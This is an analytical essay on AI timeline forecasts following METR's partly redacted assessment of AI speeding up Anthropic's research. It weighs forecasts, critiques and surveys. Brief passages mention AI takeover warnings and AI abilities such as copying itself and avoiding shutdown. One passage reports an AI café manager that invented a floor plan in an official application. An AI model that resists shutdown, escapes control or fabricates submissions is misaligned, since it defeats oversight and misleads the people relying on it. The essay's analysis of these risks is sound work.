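A graph of scores can't show why they rose. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

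Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the material could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Cotra, it also includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full report might not arrive at 80%.

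METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's public statements in August understated its progress. A document it published said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold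 for automated research.

### From twice as fast to a SAR in 2027

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much AI itself was speeding up progress, and Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's estimates. The overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, a gain of 0.9. If 80% of that gain comes from AI, then AI adds 0.72 to the original pace of 1, which gives a factor of about 1.7.

The result surprised them. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

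They forecast with the model before repairing it, using its August inputs and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. They compared the result with several simple extrapolations.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only matching simulations | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
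| Extrapolation of the uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Davidson's model gives its date only if better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating. The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because most of the simulations that passed the first filter had a larger speed-up.

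The forecasters concluded from these results that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group published quickly because it considered the news urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

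Most of the methods use data from one company, so their agreement means less than it seems to. The later steps in the argument from METR's graph to an AGI date also have weaker evidence behind them.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores are rising faster | 1.9 times the old pace | Measurement, with a wide range |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration | About 80% | METR's judgement of largely redacted evidence |
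| AI speeds up overall progress | 1.7 times | Arithmetic from the two values above |
| AI's research taste is already good | About that of a median researcher, in the filtered model | A simulation that fits the 1.7 |
| TED-AI follows soon after a SAR | 35–65% before 2028 | Model and judgement |

Filtering the simulations is a sensible way to use a new measurement, but it treats the speed-up of 1.7 as if it were known. If a model gave a result only a 4% chance, that is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Starting from 4%, a speed-up that large becomes more likely than not only if METR's findings are more than 24 times as likely under it as under a smaller one. Starting from 10%, to allow for mistakes in the model, they need to be more than nine times as likely. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, with 80% of the increase credited to AI, implies a speed-up from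 AI of between 1.2 and 2.6.

The filter also selects futures that were rare in the August model. If their low probability was justified, the forecast depends on the strange combinations of inputs that produced them. If the model's equations were wrong, the forecast still depends on those equations, because they generated the rare futures too.

The straight-line extrapolation, which is easier to check, reaches a SAR in September 2027, about twelve months after September 2026. At 1.4 times the old pace, the figure for all developers, the same progress would take about sixteen months, until January 2028. At the old pace it would take 23 months, until August 2028, which is still earlier than the median Kokotajlo gave in August. So the revision depends more on how little improvement the group thinks is still needed than on how fast AI is improving. How much is needed depends on AI's research taste,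 which METR did not publish a measure of. METR did report that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

A large revision can be rational. Lifland's August forecast implied less than a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and the chance of a SAR by then could be no higher, because a SAR cannot arrive before an Automated Coder. Under Carlsmith's limit, a rational forecaster at 20% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%.

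### Cotra, Davidson, Christiano and Patel

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates that researchers must be working about ten times faster for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, which grows through both more training computation and better algorithms. Let c and s be the old yearly growth from computation and algorithms, measured in orders of magnitude. If total growth doubles from c + s to 2(c + s) while training computation keeps growing at its old rate, growth from algorithms must rise from s to c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times as fast. This factor is 3 if the two contributed equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as computation. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up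 and AI's share of it.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in which case output grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need a growing speed-up to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, she arrives at a speed-up of roughly ten times. She stresses that this means every researcher doing everything ten times faster, which would achieve far more than having ten times as many researchers.

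The squaring makes her answer very sensitive to METR's estimates. The table shows the same calculation with equal contributions from computation and algorithms, without adjusting for discoveries becoming harder to make.

| Overall pace | Share due to AI | Speed-up from AI | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 80% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.45 | 3.6 |
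| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.7 | 6 |
| 3 times | 80% | 2.6 | 18 |

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but she did not present this as her median forecast.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon. He moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI research is automated until it produces superintelligence.

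He breaks the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings made the first stage look much stronger to him. His view of the second changed little, because a shortage of computation for experiments could still limit progress once it reaches several times today's pace. The third looked a bit stronger, because some recent progress seems to have come more easily than expected. He concluded that an intelligence explosion might or might not happen, and he was less bullish about one than the AI Futures Project seemed to be.

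Davidson had already softened one claim about computing bottlenecks. In his first version, dated 12 November, he wrote that the doubling of progress "rules out" strong views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of these views, and noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks.

Mowshowitz reports two further reactions. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano for his podcast, expects superintelligence by 2030. These timelines aren't directly comparable, because Christiano is warning about something that could happen, while Patel is giving the date he expects. The Metaculus community reacted much less, moving its date for AGI seven months earlier.

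### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but on 22 November he argued that people, including himself, had moved their forecasts too far. Three of his objections concern how much of the acceleration AI caused.

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in the computation researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased its experimental computation faster than before, because more productive researchers can use more experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computation multiplies the overall pace of progress by 1.24, even if AI's contribution doesn't change.

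That would leave most of the acceleration unexplained, since a factor of 1.24 accounts for only about a third of a 1.9-fold increase if the effects multiply. By Tadepalli's own reasoning, AI would also be partly responsible for the extra experiments, because its help made them worthwhile. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company can't keep doubling the growth of its experimental computing for long.

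Davidson anticipated part of this objection. He argued that someone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should conclude that AI progress has become easier, which is also a reason to expect faster progress. He made an exception for cases where inputs such as hiring or experimental computation also grew much faster, which Tadepalli suspects happened here.

The next objection is about self-reported uplift. Anthropic staff reported their speed-up by choosing an emoji in informal Slack polls, and the figure reached 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But Cotra noted that they fitted her estimate of ten times, and Tadepalli had used a factor of seven in his explainer to show that AI's help could explain nearly all of the acceleration.

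He now finds a sevenfold speedup implausible. By his calculation, a company whose researchers worked seven times as fast would rather lose 98% of them, or 91% of its computation for experiments, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. The 98% is also close to what the AI Futures Project requires of an Automated Coder or a SAR, neither of which exists yet.

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, and according to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computation, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. In the same model, these answers correspond to a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace by only 10–12%. His figures treat a speed-up of u as equivalent to having u² times as many researchers, so a company would keep about 2% of its researchers (1/7²) in exchange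 for a sevenfold speed-up, and giving up 40% of them corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times (the square root of 1/0.6).

The comparison somewhat understates the case for the higher figure. OpenAI's researchers compared new AI with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. They also work at a different company, and the median researcher may gain much less than the few whose work matters most. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3.

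Still, there were good reasons to distrust the polls. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Experiments also have problems. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's study from early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20%. METR's next experiment probably understated the speed-up, because keen users stayed away, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Staff who enjoy their tools may well overstate the speed-up, so the gap between 1.3 and 12 remains unresolved.

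Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery, arguing that AI's help can't yet be decisive if a developer with weaker internal AI can catch up. Many observers, including him, had stopped counting DeepMind as a frontier developer because they expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic.

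This evidence is suggestive at best. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind probably still trails on internal models, and a follower can also benefit from ideas the leaders have already found. The evidence counts more against the idea that one company's lead will keep growing than against METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving.

### From AI research to all other work

METR studied AI research at one company, so its findings bear on when a SAR will arrive, but they don't cover how long the step from a SAR to TED-AI would take. Tadepalli considers this step the main point of disagreement about superintelligence, and argues that someone who expected progress to stall there has no reason to change their mind.

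The AI Futures Project's forecast for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) depends heavily on its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a SAR arriving in 2027 and a 40% chance to TED-AI arriving before 2028. Since TED-AI would be at least as good at AI research as a SAR, these numbers imply that if a SAR does arrive in 2027, TED-AI has a two-in-three chance of arriving by the end of that year. If the SAR arrived in September, AI would have four months to master every other kind of intellectual work.

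Records of everyday work suggest that this could take longer. In Naam's comparison, extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best AI of early September an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam lists objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic has published too little comparable data to test the second objection, and he calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

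### Too far, or too late

Tadepalli also finds people's forecast revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". After METR's report, some people wrote that they felt physically ill. Evidence for later dates did not get a comparable response, though some of it came too late for the first round of revisions. OpenAI published its survey on 18 November, eight days after the AI Futures Project's new forecast. If the group weighed the evidence evenly when it made that forecast, the survey and the data on everyday tasks should move its dates at least slightly later in its next update, unless the group has specific reasons to discount them.

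Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought the move towards earlier dates was right but should have come months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for some time, and about six weeks before his post Anthropic had put its speed-up at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5. He had already made the major changes to his own forecast, so he made only minor ones after METR's report. He was surprised that METR's staff were surprised, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

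He also thought some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said that, without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

His criticism is fair to anyone who ignored the companies' statements altogether, but less fair to those who only discounted them. They had reason to do so, since Anthropic has an interest in how people see its progress and METR had found the company's earlier survey evidence weak. METR's report was news to them because an outside group had now seen the internal data and largely agreed with the company. How much that should move a forecast date depends on how far a reader trusts METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

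## What forecasters disagree about

Tadepalli and Mowshowitz disagreed about how much METR's report should change forecasts, but they had the same milestones in mind. Many other forecasts that seem to conflict describe different events, so a reader has to check that they describe the same event before treating the gap as a disagreement about AI.

### Matching two forecasts

Mowshowitz lists six events that people may mean when they discuss timelines. These events include a new AI capability, an effect on the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

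Two forecasts from 2025 differ partly because they report different statistics and date different events. Kokotajlo's scenario put superintelligence in 2027, which was the mode of his forecast. Ege Erdil, who worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before co-founding a start-up, gave a median of 2055–2060 for the year in which the US economy grows by more than 5%, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put the full automation of remote work, which is much closer to what Kokotajlo means by AGI, at around 2045.

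| Comparison | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As quoted | 2027 | 2055–2060 | 28–33 years |
| Medians for both | 2028 | 2055–2060 | 27–32 years |
| Similar milestones too | 2028 | 2045 | 17 years |

Matching the two forecasts removes between two fifths and half of the gap between them, and nearly all of that reduction comes from using the same milestone. The match is still imperfect, because Kokotajlo's AGI only has to be capable of the work, while Erdil also considers whether the world will have enough chips to do it. Matching can also widen a gap. The 2050 date from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is conditional on AGI arriving this century, and removing that condition moves the date further from Kokotajlo's.

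The remaining 17-year gap is a real disagreement, and it used to be larger. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. By April 2025, Erdil's date for nearly the same milestone had moved 18 years earlier, and Kokotajlo's had moved about a year later. As with Kokotajlo and Lifland, the gap narrowed mostly because the forecaster with the later date moved it earlier.

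A larger comparison, FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (April 2026), puts 15 forecasts on one definition, under which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The medians still range from the late 2020s to the mid-2040s, although the author admits that the definition only loosely fits what some of the forecasters predicted.

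### Whether skill at clean tasks carries over to messy work

Forecasters who predict early dates usually expect AI's gains in coding and mathematics to spread to other work. The case against this is that companies train AI most easily on work that a computer can check. A chief executive's decisions are harder to check because they may take years to show results, and even then nobody may know whether a different decision would have been better. Wiblin considers this the best argument for later dates. He expects AI to be worse at such messy work and probably to improve at it more slowly.

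In July 2026 he collected a series of tests, each closer than the last to running something in the real world, and added a new benchmark of month-long office projects.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000; a good human player could make over $60,000 |
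| AI Village | Real projects, such as fundraising and events | $2,000 raised for charity; 23 people at an event in a park |
| Café in Stockholm | Manage a real business and its two baristas | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work based on thousands of messy files | The best model fully completed about 3% of tasks |

The first result is weaker than it looks, because AI systems graded the work and the tasks are well-defined parts of jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls predicting job automation from benchmarks "fundamentally flawed", even though hundreds of experts helped build GDPval.

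The café is more realistic but harder to interpret. Its AI manager found electricity and broadband suppliers and applied for outdoor seating, but it invented the floor plan in the application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook them. Nobody ran the same café with a human manager for comparison, and Wiblin points out that most new cafés fail anyway.

Forecasters who expect AGI soon can reply that AI is improving at messy work too. Earnings on Vending-Bench rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. At that rate they would pass $60,000 in about nine months, although the best strategy in the simulation is so odd that the score may be a poor measure of business ability. Wiblin describes the progress as a move from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He knows of no test that shows whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones, so forecasters can fit their dates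 to the evidence whether they think the gap is closing or growing.

Forecasters do not necessarily disagree about clean tasks. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they too accept that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they examined Google's report that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, but they still counted the project as evidence of this ability.

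Erdil has a more theoretical reason to expect trouble with messy work. According to Moravec's paradox, some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse, because evolution prepared the human brain for some tasks and not for others. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks where they have to act on their own. He therefore expected AI to become slower and more expensive as it took on harder jobs. Redwood Research later found that AI's cost had stayed at around 3% of a human's, which counts against his prediction about expense.

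### Whether automated research runs away or stalls

Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to lead quickly to AI that can do all other intellectual work, because it would build better versions of itself. Erdil doubts this for three reasons. A researcher's job is as messy as other remote work, so AI won't automate it much sooner. Progress also depends on data and on computing power for experiments, and adding researchers can't replace either. Finally, many of the important improvements in software work only at large scale, so they may stop if computing power stops growing.

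He calls these arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubles. If his arguments are wrong, he thinks such a speed-up has about a 50% chance of happening. These figures imply that he gives his arguments about an 80% chance of being right. Someone who gave them a 40% chance would put the chance of the speed-up at 30%, so a moderate difference in confidence is enough to triple the estimate.

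A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a machine learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Better tools made that work hundreds of times faster, yet the overall pace of AI progress stayed roughly constant because the remaining problems got harder. Wiblin acknowledges that shared code differs from AI that could fully replace researchers. Researchers using a code library still have to choose which experiments to run, while an AI with better research judgement than people might get much more out of each chip.

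A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog compared the question to athletics. One generation of runners might take four seconds off the record for the mile, and the next only two. If each round of improvement brings a fraction r of the gain before it, the total gain approaches

first gain / (1 − r)

If r is one half, the record never falls by more than eight seconds in total. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The reader thought AI might well improve itself without limit, but that athletes were a poor example of this.

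METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled does not determine r, since the pace could double once and then hold steady. The company's own data are also ambiguous. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If AI could take over the checking, progress might jump. But if checking is hard to automate for the same reason that messy work is, people will remain the bottleneck, and chips may be the next one.

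Erdil's first reason can be tested fairly soon. If a SAR arrives in 2027 while AI managers still can't run a café, he will have been wrong to expect AI to automate AI research and other remote work at about the same time.

### Recent trends or the longer history of technology

Erdil accepts extrapolation but questions which trend to extend. He prefers the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, because the company publishes it every quarter. US workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in wages for work they could do from home. He scales this up to about $20 trillion for the world and takes Nvidia revenue of that size as a sign that remote work has been fully automated. Nvidia would reach that level in seven or eight years if its revenue keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, but it would take centuries if it keeps adding a constant $20 billion to its annual revenue rate every quarter,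 as it had since early 2023.

Erdil chose a path between these, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that 30%. It starts with revenue of $100 billion a year and assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Years until $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| 0% (constant percentage growth) | 8 |
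| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% (constant yearly increase) | 199 |

In the table, a mild slowdown adds only three or four years, which doesn't support Erdil's claim that any allowance for a slowdown leads to dates decades away. His better argument is that AI revenue will probably slow down much as the revenue of internet companies did. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but since 2000 it has doubled at most twice more, after inflation.

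AI revenue growth had not slowed by mid-2026. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing about eightfold a year in the first half of 2026, while the world's available computing power tripled, so revenue per chip must have been rising, at least for those companies. The price of renting a 2022 chip also rose by 50% in about half a year. In 2025 Erdil had found no increase in revenue per chip since ChatGPT came out, and saw no reason to expect a dramatic one before AI had automated much of the economy. The 2026 figures are good evidence against his premise about revenue per chip, but six months is too short to tell whether AI will avoid the slowdown that the internet later went through.

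Kapoor and Narayanan group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, which all took a long time to change the economy, according to Thompson's summary of their view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it strange that GPT-5 drew new readers to their essay. They ask how reliable people's evidence about where AI is heading could have been if disappointment with one product can change their minds.

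This is a fair criticism of people who revise their dates after every release. But someone who starts from the history of electricity could also miss a real change for years, because each new result looks small beside two centuries of precedent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July conference talk, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He added that he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI. His condition makes the view easier to test, provided that people can agree in advance on what would count as a discontinuity.

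### How fast capability becomes economic use

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue about what happens after an AI gains an ability. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains their three stages with an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt it is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work and comply with regulations.

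Narayanan's favourite evidence in 2025 was how few people used reasoning models, then the most capable kind available. O'Reilly quotes him as saying that on a given day, less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users did. In May 2026 he and Kapoor restated the argument and noted that Thompson agreed with them about jobs. US unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

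In *AI is not normal technology*, one critic grants that diffusion is slow and that AI is less reliable than its benchmark scores suggest, but still thinks AI could change human life more than any earlier technology. These views are compatible, because slow diffusion supports late dates for economic effects but doesn't determine when AI will be capable of causing them. Erdil's own two dates, which are ten to fifteen years apart, are consistent with both views.

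Diffusion also matters less for automated AI research than for almost any other use. A legal tool changes the legal profession only after many law firms adopt it, but a single AI company can speed up its research by changing how its own staff work, and Anthropic has already done much of that. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar exception for misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, but they have not made one for self-improvement. In the interview quoted by O'Reilly, Narayanan said it would follow the usual patterns.

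### Eight weeks of argument

If these disputes came from misunderstanding, long discussion should reduce them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

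The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median risk estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, while the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement.

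One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap. Halving the gap would take about fourteen cruxes that good, even if they were all independent of each other. Near-term economic effects and progress on most capabilities were weaker cruxes. But both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds.

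The project was about risk, but it also asked about dates. Both groups were confident that AI would reach something close to AGI by 2100. The median probability they gave to AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group said 2045 and the sceptics said 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need people, and others thought AI would also need strong physical abilities.

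Both sides appealed to history. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several steps, although one commenter thought they had no choice, since anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why history won't repeat itself.

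Another commenter said that an argument is probably bad if it doesn't change the minds of people with excellent forecasting records. This point was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now, because superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than experts have. The sample was also tiny, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so less committed people might have changed their minds more.

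LEAP's experts also disagree widely, including on a question that has since been answered. In the panel's early waves, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI solved one about a year later. Someone who had trusted an 81% forecaster and a 30% forecaster equally on this subject should now favour the first by 2.7 to 1. That is useful evidence about their judgement in mathematics, but a forecaster who is right about mathematics can still be wrong about other subjects, such as cafés.

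### Who is forecasting

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its own staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The question was about what would be technically possible, so different views about diffusion shouldn't explain the gap of about fifty points. The survey method explains part of it, but nowhere near all. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, explains that the public could answer "don't know" but the staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public chose "don't know", and the researchers left them out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and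 34%. The public sample also came from an opt-in online panel, which excludes people who don't use the internet. When the polling firm repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%.

Other differences in the survey may not be disagreements. Employed adults expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030, on average, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Both could be right, because the staff do more of the kind of work that AI does best. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the staff. When the researchers put the answers into an economic model, the public's answers implied median US GDP growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the staff's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that difference, so some of it may come from people generalising from their own jobs.

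Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups therefore seem to agree roughly on how automation affects jobs, but differ about how much automation is coming.

Anthropic's staff know more than most forecasters because they use the most capable models every day, sometimes before anyone else can. METR's report also largely confirmed their company's account of its progress. But people who expect AI to stall are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and those who work there stand to gain money and status from its success. They also work with colleagues who share their expectations. Inside knowledge, selection and incentives would all push the staff's answers in the same direction, so we can't tell from the 91% figure how much each contributes.

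As a group, LEAP's industry experts forecast much like the panel's other experts, even though about a quarter of them work for one of five leading AI companies. This suggests that working in the industry is not enough to produce forecasts like Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff may know more than other people in the industry, or the company may attract unusually confident people.

Chief executives have the same advantage and stronger incentives. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030".

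Incentives don't always favour early dates. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and the Dwarkesh Podcast introduces them as having timelines of 2045 or later. Kapoor and Narayanan have a newsletter and a book project that depend on AI being a normal technology. One commenter pointed out that the concerned participants in the 2023 project had a less obvious stake, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right.

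Colleagues with the same data can also disagree widely. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett says that he and Erdil were at opposite extremes of opinion within the research group, with Barnett usually at or near the early end. Neither could attribute the disagreement to the other's employer or lack of information.

Anthropic could separate some of these influences by surveying new employees before they start and again a year later. If they already expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 in the first survey, selection explains much of the 91%. If they expect it only in the second, either what they have seen there or their colleagues' views changed their minds, and scoring their answers in 2030 could show which.
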